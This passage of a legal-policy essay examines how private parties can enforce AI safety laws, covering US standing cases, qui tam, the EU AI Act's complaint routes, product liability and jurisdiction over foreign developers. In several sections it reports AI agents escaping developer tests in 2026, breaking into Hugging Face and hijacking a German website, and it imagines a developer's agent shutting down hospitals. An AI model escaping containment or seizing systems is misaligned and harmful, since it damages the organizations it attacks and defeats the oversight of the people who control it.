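xAI's own motion failed on October 30. It had argued that the NAACP could not show a direct personal injury, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*, and that citizen suits are unconstitutional. The constitutional argument is that Article II gives executive power to the president, so Congress cannot hand the enforcement of public law to private groups. Brown answered that groups like the NAACP do not use the president's power, because they sue in their own name and the penalties address their own injuries, as The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) reports. Both rulings could reach an appeals court, and Arnold & Porter's *Court Rejects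 Government's Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits* (2026) expects an appeal to matter for citizen suits generally.

The case is good evidence about politics and capture, because the state regulator saw no violation and the federal government sided with the company. *Musk's xAI Is Showing Us Exactly Why We Need Public Interest Lawsuits*, a Common Dreams opinion article about the company's earlier Memphis site, calls private suits a "final backstop" for such situations. It responds to Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson's book *Abundance*, which argues that such suits now mostly delay useful projects. The suit has not delayed xAI so far. The site in this case had at least 27 turbines in April and 69 by October, and in mid-November Brown had yet to rule on the NAACP's request for an injunction.

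The NAACP can more easily show injury because people near the plant breathe its exhaust. Plaintiffs under a citizen-suit clause in a federal AI law would still have to show an injury, and most people who fear an AI model have no comparable physical exposure to it.

In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), residents had stopped swimming and fishing in a river because a company was discharging too much mercury into it. The trial judge found no proof of harm to the river, but the Supreme Court held that the residents' reasonable response to a continuing violation was an injury, and that penalties paid to the government would redress it by deterring the company. Hillcrest Hospital could make a similar argument if it had disconnected its systems because Meridian kept violating its framework.

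In *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), a steel company had failed for years to file required reports on hazardous chemicals, then filed them all after an environmental group gave notice of a suit. The Supreme Court held that the group lacked standing because fines for past lateness would go to the Treasury and would not remedy the group's injury. An AI developer could defeat a federal citizen suit in the same way by publishing its overdue safety report after receiving notice but before the suit is filed.

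A state court need not follow *Steel Co.*, and California already has a much looser rule on who can sue. Under Proposition 65, a 1986 law on warnings about toxic chemicals, any person can sue "in the public interest" after 60 days' notice and keep a quarter of the penalty. The law has led to warnings on thousands of products, but most of the money in private settlements has gone to lawyers. In 2018 a judge ruled against coffee sellers that had posted no cancer warnings, and the state then had to exempt coffee. A similar clause in SB 53 would work better if it covered only serious breaches, such as hiding an incident or skipping a promised test.

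### A right to information

Congress has more freedom when it gives people a right to information. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), voters wanted the Federal Election Commission to treat a lobbying group, the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, as a political committee, which would have required it to disclose its donors and spending. The Supreme Court held that the voters had suffered an injury in fact because they could not get information that, on their reading, the law required the group to publish, even though every other voter shared that injury.

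If Congress had given every resident a right to see developers' frameworks, test results and incident reports, and to sue for them, Hunt could have sued OpenAI without showing that AI would harm him. Redressability would also be simple, because an order to publish a report would give him the information whatever OpenAI's rivals did.

*TransUnion* narrowed informational standing a little. Some of the plaintiffs complained that a credit bureau had sent them required information in the wrong format, and the Court found no injury because they had identified no "downstream consequences". A careful plaintiff would therefore explain what she needs the information for. A hospital could easily say that it needs the information to choose which AI agents to let into its network, and a voter could say that she needs it to compare candidates on AI policy, which is roughly the argument that succeeded in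 *Akins*.

A right to information would not stop a dangerous model, but plaintiffs could use it to get evidence for a suit that might. With such a right, Hillcrest might have obtained the escape records it could not get from Meridian. A detailed incident report might teach attackers something, but the existing statutes already allow redactions for security, and a judge could inspect the disputed passages privately, as judges do with government secrets.

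### Fixed damages

A legislature can also set damages in advance, as California did with the $1,000 in SB 243, so that a plaintiff need not prove the amount of her loss. In federal court, she must still show a concrete injury.

Thomas Robins sued the search site Spokeo for publishing a profile that wrongly described him as wealthy, married and employed. A federal statute allowed him up to $1,000 for a willful violation. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a violation of the statute was not automatically an injury, since an error such as a wrong zip code might harm nobody. It sent the case back for reconsideration.

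In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the credit bureau had marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and had sent the reports of 1,853 of them to businesses. The Court held, five to four, that those 1,853 could recover damages for the false label and the other 6,332 could not, because the risk that the bureau would send their reports was not a concrete harm.

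In AI cases, the *TransUnion* rule would remove most of the deterrent. Suppose Congress awarded $1,000 to every patient whose hospital a developer exposed to an untested agent, and Meridian exposed hospitals serving ten million patients. Meridian would be liable for $10 billion under the statute. But under *TransUnion*, the 200 Lakeside patients whose operations the hospital canceled could collect $200,000 in total, and a federal judge would dismiss almost everyone else's claims.

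In *Article III's Constraints on the Legislative Power*, Beske (2026) argues that the Court has taken from Congress the power to act before harm occurs. Her main example is a 2003 law against printing more than the last five digits of a card number on a receipt. Regulators rarely see receipts, so Congress let customers who noticed violations sue for up to $1,000. Since *TransUnion*, nearly every federal court has dismissed such suits because nobody had yet stolen the customer's identity. She notes that in *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), decided in the same term as *TransUnion*, the Court let a plaintiff sue over a violated right without evidence of actual damage.

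The majority answered that, without a requirement of concrete harm, Congress could let virtually any citizen sue virtually any defendant over virtually any federal law. That worry is fair for trivial violations, but Beske's argument is stronger for AI than for receipts because nobody could sue after a large enough catastrophe. *TransUnion* still allows suits for injunctions, but only by plaintiffs who can prove the size of the risk.

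Some state legislatures have more freedom than Congress to authorize suits without proof of concrete harm. Beske notes that courts in Florida and Indiana have adopted much of the federal reasoning, and that the Illinois Supreme Court in 2025 rejected a federal statutory claim against Walgreens because the risk was speculative. In the same year, a California appeals court let a debt-collection suit proceed without proof of concrete harm. A fixed-damages clause in SB 53 would therefore probably work in California's courts, though the same clause in a federal statute would fail in most cases.

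### A reward for suing in the government's name

Congress can also let a private person sue over an injury to the government. Under the False Claims Act, someone who knows of fraud against the United States can sue on its behalf and keep up to 30 percent of any money recovered. Lawyers call this a *qui tam* suit, and the person who brings it a relator. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), a former employee accused a state agency of overcharging the federal government for staff time. The Supreme Court held that he had standing because Congress had in effect assigned him part of the government's claim. He still lost, because the act did not allow such suits against states.

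This design would suit AI safety well, since employees are the most likely to know that a company has broken its plan. Beske describes Jonathan Siegel's proposal to convert fixed damages generally into *qui tam* awards to get around *TransUnion*. But the penalties would have to rise, because a 30 percent share of SB 53's maximum is $300,000, which might not tempt an engineer with millions in company stock. The same share of the $30 million penalty in New York's original bill would have been $9 million.

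It is also unclear how far *Stevens* extends. The Court found that fraud injures both the government's finances and its sovereignty, meaning its interest in having people obey its laws. A developer that ignores its safety plan takes no money from the Treasury, so the relator would hold only a share of the sovereignty injury. If Congress can assign that injury alone, it can let anyone sue in the government's name over any violation of federal law. The justices who decided *TransUnion* might well object.

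*Qui tam* suits also face a broader constitutional challenge. In *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), Justice Thomas wrote in dissent that there are substantial arguments that they violate Article II. Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett agreed that the Court should consider the question in an appropriate case. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida held in *Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates* that a relator exercises executive power without a proper appointment, and the ruling was appealed to the Eleventh Circuit.

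Brown's reasoning in the xAI case does not help relators, because she upheld citizen suits on the ground that the plaintiffs sue in their own name, whereas relators sue in the government's. *Polansky* also confirmed that the government can usually have a relator's suit dismissed over the relator's objection, a power the Justice Department failed to establish against the NAACP. A *qui tam* clause would therefore be a weak remedy when senior officials are reluctant to enforce the law for political reasons, although it would help when an understaffed agency had not noticed the violation.

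### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several of these designs. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to put advanced models through an Energy Department testing program before release. The bill relies on the government to collect a penalty of at least $1 million a day from developers that ignore the requirement. Under SB 53, the maximum penalty for an entire violation is $1 million.

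The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley in the same month, would create a federal product liability claim that injured people and federal and state attorneys general could bring. Plaintiffs like the Raines would easily meet Article III's standing requirements under that bill. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, from May 2025, would give employees a federal retaliation claim similar to the one in SB 53. None of the three bills would help a person who fears a catastrophe but has not yet lost anything.

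Under the draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web. If judges read "imminent" as they do in standing cases, the government would face much the same obstacle that defeated Hunt. A judge could find no imminent risk in a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a million deaths over the next two years, even though its expected toll is 1,000 lives.

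Anthropic has a reason to want a judge involved. In June 2026 the government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, and the company disabled both for every customer, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026). Anthropic disputed the basis for the order, saying the reported weakness was minor and other public models could find the same flaws. A court hearing would protect developers from mistaken or vindictive orders, but it does not require so strict a test. Congress could let an agency hold a model back for 60 days on evidence of a substantial risk, then require it to persuade a judge or release the model.

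The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic conceded that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. That wording may matter more to private plaintiffs than the test for blocking a model. They would lose little if Congress displaced only the penalties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, since they cannot sue for those anyway. But if Congress displaced every state rule on AI safety, developers could argue that suits like the Raines' were barred too, and the only plaintiff left might be a government that had to prove imminence.

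## The EU AI Act: complaints, regulators and courts

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can already restrict a frontier model without first persuading a judge that a catastrophe is imminent. It enforces the AI Act, which puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks) in Europe, wherever those companies are based. Private people have very little power to make the Commission enforce those duties.

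### What the Commission can do

Every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, give certain information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A model normally counts as posing a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. Its provider (the company that develops and markets it) must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. For models already on the market before August 2, 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025).

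The Commission works through its AI Office, which gained enforcement powers over model providers on August 2, 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand information, test a model and require a company to correct a breach. It can also impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. If Meridian had a turnover of €20 billion, it could owe €600 million, while one violation of California's SB 53 could cost it at most $1 million. The office is hiring 38 more people to monitor AI companies, according to Fortune (2026).

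*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, its source code and every level of access the company's own employees have when it tests the model. A private plaintiff like Hillcrest Hospital could not get nearly as much access at the start of a case.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. In urgent cases, the July 2026 procedural rules also let the Commission provisionally bar a model from the market before it opens formal proceedings. A developer might challenge that power in court, because it appears in the Commission's own rules and not in the Act. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at an Irish firm, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot keep a model off the European market and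 can do no more than impose fines, which is inconsistent with Article 93. He makes a stronger objection that a restriction might not matter if people can still reach the model online.

### Who can complain

Suppose that Meridian sells its models in Europe and that Elena Ricci, who lives in Milan, has good reason to think the company skipped a risk evaluation that the Act requires.

Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a market surveillance authority, a national body that checks whether products are safe and lawful. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that the complainant needs no specific interest. But Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power over the duties on general-purpose models, so the Italian authority could not act on her complaint.

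The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, did not change Articles 85 and 88 to 94, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. It did let the AI Office act on Article 85 complaints about the AI systems it supervises, which include most chatbots whose maker also developed the underlying model. The instructions for the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* exclude breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain most of the duties on models. Ricci could therefore use the form to complain that Meridian's chatbot does not disclose that it is an AI, but she could not use it for her real complaint.

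The authority must take a valid complaint into account, but the Act gives the complainant no right to a decision and no right to sue if none comes. By contrast, the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets a person go to court if the authority handling her complaint has not reported on it within three months.

Downstream providers, meaning companies that build AI systems on somebody else's model, can complain under Article 89 about breaches of the duties on model providers. A firm that sells hospital software based on Meridian's model would qualify, but a hospital that uses the software would not. If the complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the firm's views before closing them. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that the firm must give its name and that the company it accuses can obtain access to the file,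 so a firm whose product depends on Meridian may prefer not to complain.

If a scientific panel of independent experts suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a formal alert under Article 90. Ricci can write to the panel's members, but they don't have to answer her.

| Route | Who may use it | Does it cover the duties on models? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
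| Article 85 complaint | Anyone | No | The authority takes the complaint into account |
| Article 89 complaint | Companies that build on the model | Yes | A hearing before the Commission closes any proceedings |
| Article 90 alert | The scientific panel | Yes | The Commission may investigate |
| Anonymous tip to the AI Office | People who work with AI companies | Yes | The Commission may investigate |
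| Representative action | Approved consumer groups | Probably | A judge can order the company to stop |

The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who work with AI companies better than SB 53 does. It covers contractors as well as employees, and it can protect someone who goes to the press after the authorities have failed to act.

### Suits by consumer groups

Ricci's best chance of bringing Meridian to court is to persuade a consumer group to sue. The Representative Actions Directive of 2020 lets organizations that a member state has approved sue a business over breaches of listed EU laws that harm or may harm consumers collectively. Article 110 of the AI Act added the Act to that list, effective July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

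A group that seeks an injunction under the directive does not have to prove that any consumer lost anything or that the company was careless. The San Francisco nonprofits, by contrast, must satisfy California's "lost money or property" rule. Compensation under the directive is harder to get, because a group can collect only money that consumers could already claim under another law.

Meridian would object that only the Commission can enforce model duties. The consumer group could answer that Article 88 divides work among regulators and does not mention courts, and that Article 110 lists the Act without exceptions. A Dutch court faced a similar question under the Digital Services Act, which also reserves enforcement of some of the largest platforms' duties for the Commission. In October 2025, in a suit by the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, the court ordered Meta to let users keep a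 feed that does not rely on profiling, although Meta argued that such disputes belonged with the Commission. The consumer group has the better argument, but the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has not settled the point for AI models.

A competitor might not need a consumer group to sue. In *Muñoz v. Frumar* (2002), the Court of Justice held that a fruit company could sue a rival for breaking EU rules on grape labelling, even though the rules did not provide for such suits. By the same reasoning, a developer that had paid for the evaluations Meridian skipped might be able to sue Meridian. No court has yet applied *Muñoz* to the AI Act, and a judge might distinguish duties meant to protect the public from rules meant to keep trade fair.

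### Why a citizen can hardly sue the Commission

Ricci might instead try to sue the Commission for not acting against Meridian. Under the EU treaties, a private person who challenges a decision addressed to someone else must normally show that it is of "direct and individual concern" to her.

The Court of Justice defined individual concern in *Plaumann v. Commission* (1963). Germany had asked the Commission for permission to lower its customs duty on clementines, and the Commission had refused. Plaumann, a German importer, challenged the refusal. The court held that a decision must affect the plaintiff because of attributes peculiar to him, or circumstances that set him apart from everyone else, much as if the Commission had addressed it to him. Plaumann lost because anyone could start importing clementines.

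The *Plaumann* test for standing is stricter than Article III's. In *FEC v. Akins*, American voters could sue over an injury that every other voter shared, because the injury was concrete. Under *Plaumann*, applicants lack standing if a measure affects them only as members of a group that anybody might join.

The test also defeated climate plaintiffs in *Carvalho* (2021). A Swedish youth association and farming and tourism families from five EU countries, Kenya and Fiji challenged the EU's 2018 climate laws to get deeper cuts in emissions, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-565/19 P* (2021). They argued that climate change harmed each family differently, and that under *Plaumann*, the more widespread a harm was, the fewer people could sue over it. The EU's courts answered that climate change affects everyone in some way and that differences in its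 effects do not single anyone out. The families also alleged a violation of their fundamental rights, but that did not distinguish them either, according to ClimaTalk's *Armando Carvalho and Others v. European Parliament and Council* (2022). Someone suing over the fear that an AI model might kill everybody would have an even weaker claim to standing.

In May 2002 the lower of the EU's two main courts tried to loosen the clementine test. It would have let a person challenge a general rule that definitely and immediately restricted her rights, however many others the rule affected. Less than three months later the Court of Justice refused to follow, reasoning that only the member states could change the system, by amending the treaties. That reasoning is not very convincing, because although the words "individual concern" are in the treaty, the clementine test is the court's own reading of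 them.

Ricci could also try the treaties' action for failure to act. She would first have to call on the Commission to act and then wait two months. If it replied that it would not investigate, the reply would legally end its failure to act, and she could only challenge the refusal, under *Plaumann*. If it stayed silent, she would have to show that the missing decision concerned her directly and individually and that the Commission had a duty to take it. But the AI Act mostly provides that the Commission "may" use its powers. In *Star Fruit v. Commission* (1989), a Belgian banana trader could not make the Commission take France to court, because the Commission was free to decide whether to do so. American agencies have much the same freedom under *Heckler v. Chaney*.

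The Court of Justice tells people in Ricci's position to use their national courts, which can refer questions of EU law to it. That works when a national authority applies the EU rule and a citizen can sue it. No national authority enforces the duties on general-purpose models, so Ricci has nobody to sue in Italy except Meridian.

A member state can sue the Commission without showing individual concern. A downstream provider also has a reasonable chance of establishing standing, because in *Metro v. Commission* (1977) the Court of Justice let a wholesaler with a legal right to complain about a manufacturer's sales practices challenge the Commission's decision to allow them. Article 89 gives downstream providers a comparable right to complain.

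EU lawmakers have already created a route to court that avoids the *Plaumann* test in environmental law. Environmental groups, and since 2023 any 4,000 people from at least five member states, can ask the Commission to review an act or omission that may break environmental law, and can challenge its reply in court. A similar clause in the AI Act would give Ricci a route to court that requires broad support but no special injury.

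### KlimaSeniorinnen: the association gets in

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is not an EU court, hears complaints against the 46 countries of the Council of Europe. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024), it took another approach to a danger that threatens everybody.

Four older women and an association with more than 2,000 members argued that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change, which exposes older women to deadly heat waves. The court rejected the four women's complaints as inadmissible, because an individual must show particularly intense exposure and a pressing need for protection of her own. It admitted the association's complaint. An association must be lawfully established, exist to defend people against climate threats and be genuinely qualified to represent them, but it does not have to show that any of its members could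 have sued alone. Sixteen of the 17 judges then found that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life.

American law, by contrast, requires a group to name at least one injured member, and the forest groups in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* lost because they could not. The Strasbourg rule would suit AI risk well because it prevents millions of separate suits while still letting someone bring the case.

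The climate ruling would not transfer easily to AI, though. The court stressed the special features of climate change, including a scientific consensus that AI risk lacks. The EU has not joined the human rights convention, so an Italian association would have to sue Italy, and Italy would reply that the Commission has the power over AI models. An association in Britain or Switzerland would have an easier case, because those countries kept that power. Even a win may achieve little quickly. Two months after the ruling, the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough.

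Labus (2026), in *The End of Plaumann in Climate Litigation*, asks whether the Court of Justice will keep its restrictive approach to standing after *KlimaSeniorinnen*. The Court probably will for now, because the Strasbourg ruling does not bind it and it has already rejected the argument that *Plaumann* leaves people without protection.

### Damages: the new Product Liability Directive

A new Product Liability Directive will soon make it easier for people already injured by an AI product to claim compensation in Europe. It covers products marketed after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software as a product. As under the 1985 directive it replaces, victims do not have to prove carelessness.

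Suppose that an agent Meridian sells in Italy shuts down a Milan hospital, and the delay to Ricci's surgery leaves her disabled. She must still prove a defect, her injury and the link between them, but the directive helps her in several ways:

- Once she has made her claim plausible, the judge can order Meridian to disclose relevant evidence.
- The judge must presume a defect if Meridian withholds that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
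- The judge must presume causation if the product is defective and her injury is of a kind that typically results from the defect.
- If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely.

Meridian can rebut each presumption. If the Raines could use these rules and had established a defect, OpenAI would have to prove that Adam would probably have died anyway. A Commission finding that a developer had skipped a required evaluation might also help victims establish a defect, if judges accept that the AI Act's duties on models are product safety rules.

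The directive has large gaps for AI safety. Only individuals can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property not used solely for work, and loss of data not used for work at all. The Milan hospital could not recover its own losses, and Hugging Face could not recover anything. A company is also not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market, which would normally protect a developer whose agent escaped from a test.

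The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have filled part of that gap. It covered negligence suits, including those brought by companies. If a developer had broken a duty of care and the breach had probably influenced its AI's behavior, judges would have presumed that the breach caused that behavior. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Industry groups had argued that the product rules were enough. The 2026 break-ins by escaped agents are a good counterexample, because the victims were organizations and the agents were not on sale. In Europe, such victims now have to rely on each country's ordinary negligence law.

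### The break-ins of 2026

The agents that escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests gave the AI Office its first serious case. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they told the public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

In late August the Commission used its new powers for the first time, sending requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Most of them had to answer questions about copyright and training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes a separate set of questions on security, outside evaluation and monitoring, which went to developers the Commission has not named.

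By September 7 OpenAI had also sent the Commission an incident report about a German website that its agents had hijacked in the spring and turned into a bulletin board for other agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. The scientific panel met on October 9, and the AI Office then sent Anthropic and OpenAI questions based on the panel's advice, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. None of the news reports mentions a formal alert under Article 90.

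On December 4 Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. If the plan holds, the Commission will have opened formal proceedings about half a year after the first disclosure, without anyone having sued it.

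#### Does the Act cover a test?

The companies' best defense is Article 2, which excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

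That is sensible policy, but the Act's text only weakly supports it. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of business, and a company does not supply a model by losing control of it. The Act's definition of real-world testing covers trials that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, not escapes. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that lawmakers would have to update it if the exemption covered such incidents.

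The Commission has better arguments. It told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and the Act's preamble supports this where internal use affects the rights of people in the EU. The exemption also ends once a model is on sale, so a developer cannot invoke it for later tests of that model. Article 55 requires providers to reduce risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The Commission could therefore wait until a model reaches Europe and then examine how the company had tested it. Bloomberg's sources expect a similar argument, that the incidents were failures of risk assessment during internal research.

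OpenAI would have another defense against a Commission fine. Its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the Act's article on fines for model providers applied only from August 2. A judge would probably reject a fine for conduct that had ended by then. The Commission would have to rely on a failure that continued into August, such as poor containment or an inadequate report.

#### Reach over American companies

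Being American does not exempt either company from the Act. Article 2 covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, even if it has no office there, and a provider outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there. Both companies have signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary document that providers can use to show that they comply.

The Act thus works like the California pork law that the US Supreme Court let stand. It sets conditions for selling in Europe, and American developers can meet them at home. The EU therefore avoids the main objection to Florida's request, which is that one state would be forbidding work that other states allow. But a company that trained a dangerous model in Texas and never offered it in Europe would have no obligations under the rules on models. The Act reaches some foreign AI systems if people in the EU use their output, but its preamble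 limits this to output that the company intended for use there, and OpenAI presumably did not intend its agents to take over a German website.

If the EU removed a model from its market, the company could keep testing its next model in California. The order Tamlyn Hunt wanted for Hawaii has the same weakness. The threat of removal may still work better for Europe than for Hawaii, because a company that could lose a market of 450 million people has a strong reason to fix its test environments, even though the Commission cannot inspect them by force.

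## DeepSeek and Clearview AI: reaching foreign developers

OpenAI and Anthropic have good reason to answer the European Commission's questions because they want to keep selling in Europe. A company with less to lose can ignore a foreign regulator, and DeepSeek and Clearview AI have come close to doing so. DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, China, runs a chatbot and publishes the weights of its models. Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool for searching them.

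Legal action against a foreign company has four requirements. The law must cover what the company did, the court must have power over it, someone must formally deliver the legal papers, and someone must be able to make the company obey.

### Does the law apply?

On January 28, 2025, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked DeepSeek what it did with Italians' personal data. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it.

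The GDPR covers a company with no European office if it offers services to people in the EU or monitors their behavior there. *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), a decision by Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, found that the DeepSeek website still worked in Italy and that registered users could still log in. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was plainly offering the service to Italians and ordered the company to immediately stop processing their data.

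The Garante's legal reasoning was sound, but the order had little visible effect. DeepSeek had already removed the app on its own, and the authority had no direct way to make it comply with the rest of the order.

DeepSeek was more cooperative with Italy's competition authority, which opened an investigation in June 2025 into whether the company had failed to warn users that its chatbot may give false information. DeepSeek offered binding commitments and the authority closed the case, according to Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek* (2026). Within a year, a company that had denied operating in Italy was promising a regulator there to inform customers better. This was probably because a clearer warning is cheap, while keeping Italians' data out of China would mean rebuilding the service.

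Clearview has a better argument than DeepSeek because it says it has no customers in the EU. In May 2022 the UK's Information Commissioner fined it £7.5 million and ordered it to delete British residents' data. A tribunal sided with Clearview in 2023 because the company's clients were foreign police and security agencies. Three Upper Tribunal judges reversed that ruling in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). They held that a company can monitor people's behavior without any human watching, by automatically collecting and sorting images for later use. They also held that the law covers a company whose data processing relates to someone else's monitoring, such as a customer's.

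A foreign AI developer that never monitors anyone in Britain might therefore come under British data protection law if its customers use its model to profile people there.

Clearview appealed, and *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal* (Crane, 2026) puts the hearing in the week of October 19, 2026. Clearview argued that the law covers only companies that do the monitoring themselves, and that the deletion order would put it out of business, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. The press does not appear to have reported a ruling. In Canada, British Columbia's highest court ruled against Clearview in February 2026 even though the company had stopped doing business in the province, according to BLG's *Beyond BC* (2026).

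#### The American presumption

Under the presumption against extraterritoriality, American courts read a federal statute to cover only conduct in the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise.

In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australian investors who had bought an Australian bank's shares on an Australian exchange blamed their losses on fraud at the bank's Florida subsidiary. The Supreme Court rejected their claim because Congress had focused the securities law on share sales in the United States, so the alleged fraud in Florida was not enough.

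*RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016) is more important for private plaintiffs. The European Community accused an American tobacco company of helping drug gangs launder money. Congress had extended parts of the federal racketeering law to conduct abroad, but the Supreme Court held that the clause allowing private suits covered only injuries suffered in the United States.

In *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023), an Oklahoma maker of remote controls for heavy machinery had won about $96 million from former European distributors who sold copies under its brand, mostly outside the United States. All nine justices agreed to set aside the award. Five held that the infringing conduct itself must take place in American commerce. The other four would have counted foreign conduct likely to confuse American consumers.

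The *Abitron* majority's approach could weaken a federal AI safety law. Suppose Congress requires developers to test their models, and a laboratory in Hangzhou skips a test before its model harms patients in Ohio. If a judge decides that the law focuses on testing, the violation took place in China. Congress can avoid this by stating that the duty covers any model available to people in the United States, wherever the developer trained it. It similarly extended the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 2001 to computers abroad whose use affects American commerce.

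Negligence claims are less difficult because they do not depend on a federal statute. Judges usually apply the law of the place where the injury happened, or follow a similar rule.

### Does the court have power over the company?

A state court always has personal jurisdiction over a company that is incorporated or has its headquarters in the state. To sue a company in another state, the plaintiff must normally show that the company directed its conduct at that state, that the claim arises from or relates to that conduct, and that the suit would be fair.

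In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected an argument online businesses had made for years, that they aimed at no state in particular because their websites worked the same way everywhere. Brandon Briskin, a Californian, bought clothes online through a payment system run by Shopify, a Canadian company, and alleged that Shopify secretly took his personal data and tracked him. The court let him sue in California and overruled its earlier decisions that had required a company to treat the state differently from others. The judges reasoned that, under the old rule, a company could target all 50 states and escape suit in each.

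*Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal Jurisdiction Law* (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, 2025) criticizes the ruling. The worry is reasonable for the owner of a small website, who might now have to defend a suit wherever a visitor lives, but it is less persuasive for a developer with millions of American users.

A Californian who sued DeepSeek for misusing what she typed into its chatbot would have a case much like Briskin's. Suing DeepSeek over its downloadable models would be harder. If a programmer in Fresno downloaded the weights from a public website and built an agent that damaged Hillcrest Hospital's computers, DeepSeek might never have dealt with the programmer or the hospital. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a New Jersey worker could not sue an English manufacturer in New Jersey over the machine that injured him there,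 because the company had sold its machines through an American distributor without targeting the state.

If an agent escapes from a foreign laboratory and shuts down Hillcrest, a California hospital, jurisdiction is harder to establish because the laboratory did not target anyone. The Supreme Court held in *Walden v. Fiore* (2014) that an injury to a state's resident does not by itself connect the defendant to the state. If the laboratory also sold the same model in California, Hillcrest could rely on *Ford v. Montana* (2021) to argue that its claim "relates to" those sales. If it sold nothing there, a California court might lack jurisdiction over it.

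Congress has more power than the states to bring foreign defendants into American courts. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), victims of attacks in Israel and the West Bank relied on a 2019 federal law. It provides that the PLO and the Palestinian Authority accept the jurisdiction of American courts if they make certain payments connected with attacks on Americans or carry on certain activities in the United States. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, holding that the Fifth Amendment restricts Congress less than the Fourteenth Amendment restricts the states.

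The Court did not set the outer limits of that power, as Cleary Gottlieb's *U.S. Supreme Court Rules On Fifth Amendment Due Process Analysis* (2025) notes. It relied on the law's connection to the United States and to sensitive foreign policy questions. A law that let Americans sue any foreign developer whose model injured them at home would probably survive a due process challenge, since an injury in Ohio is more closely connected to the United States than an attack in the West Bank.

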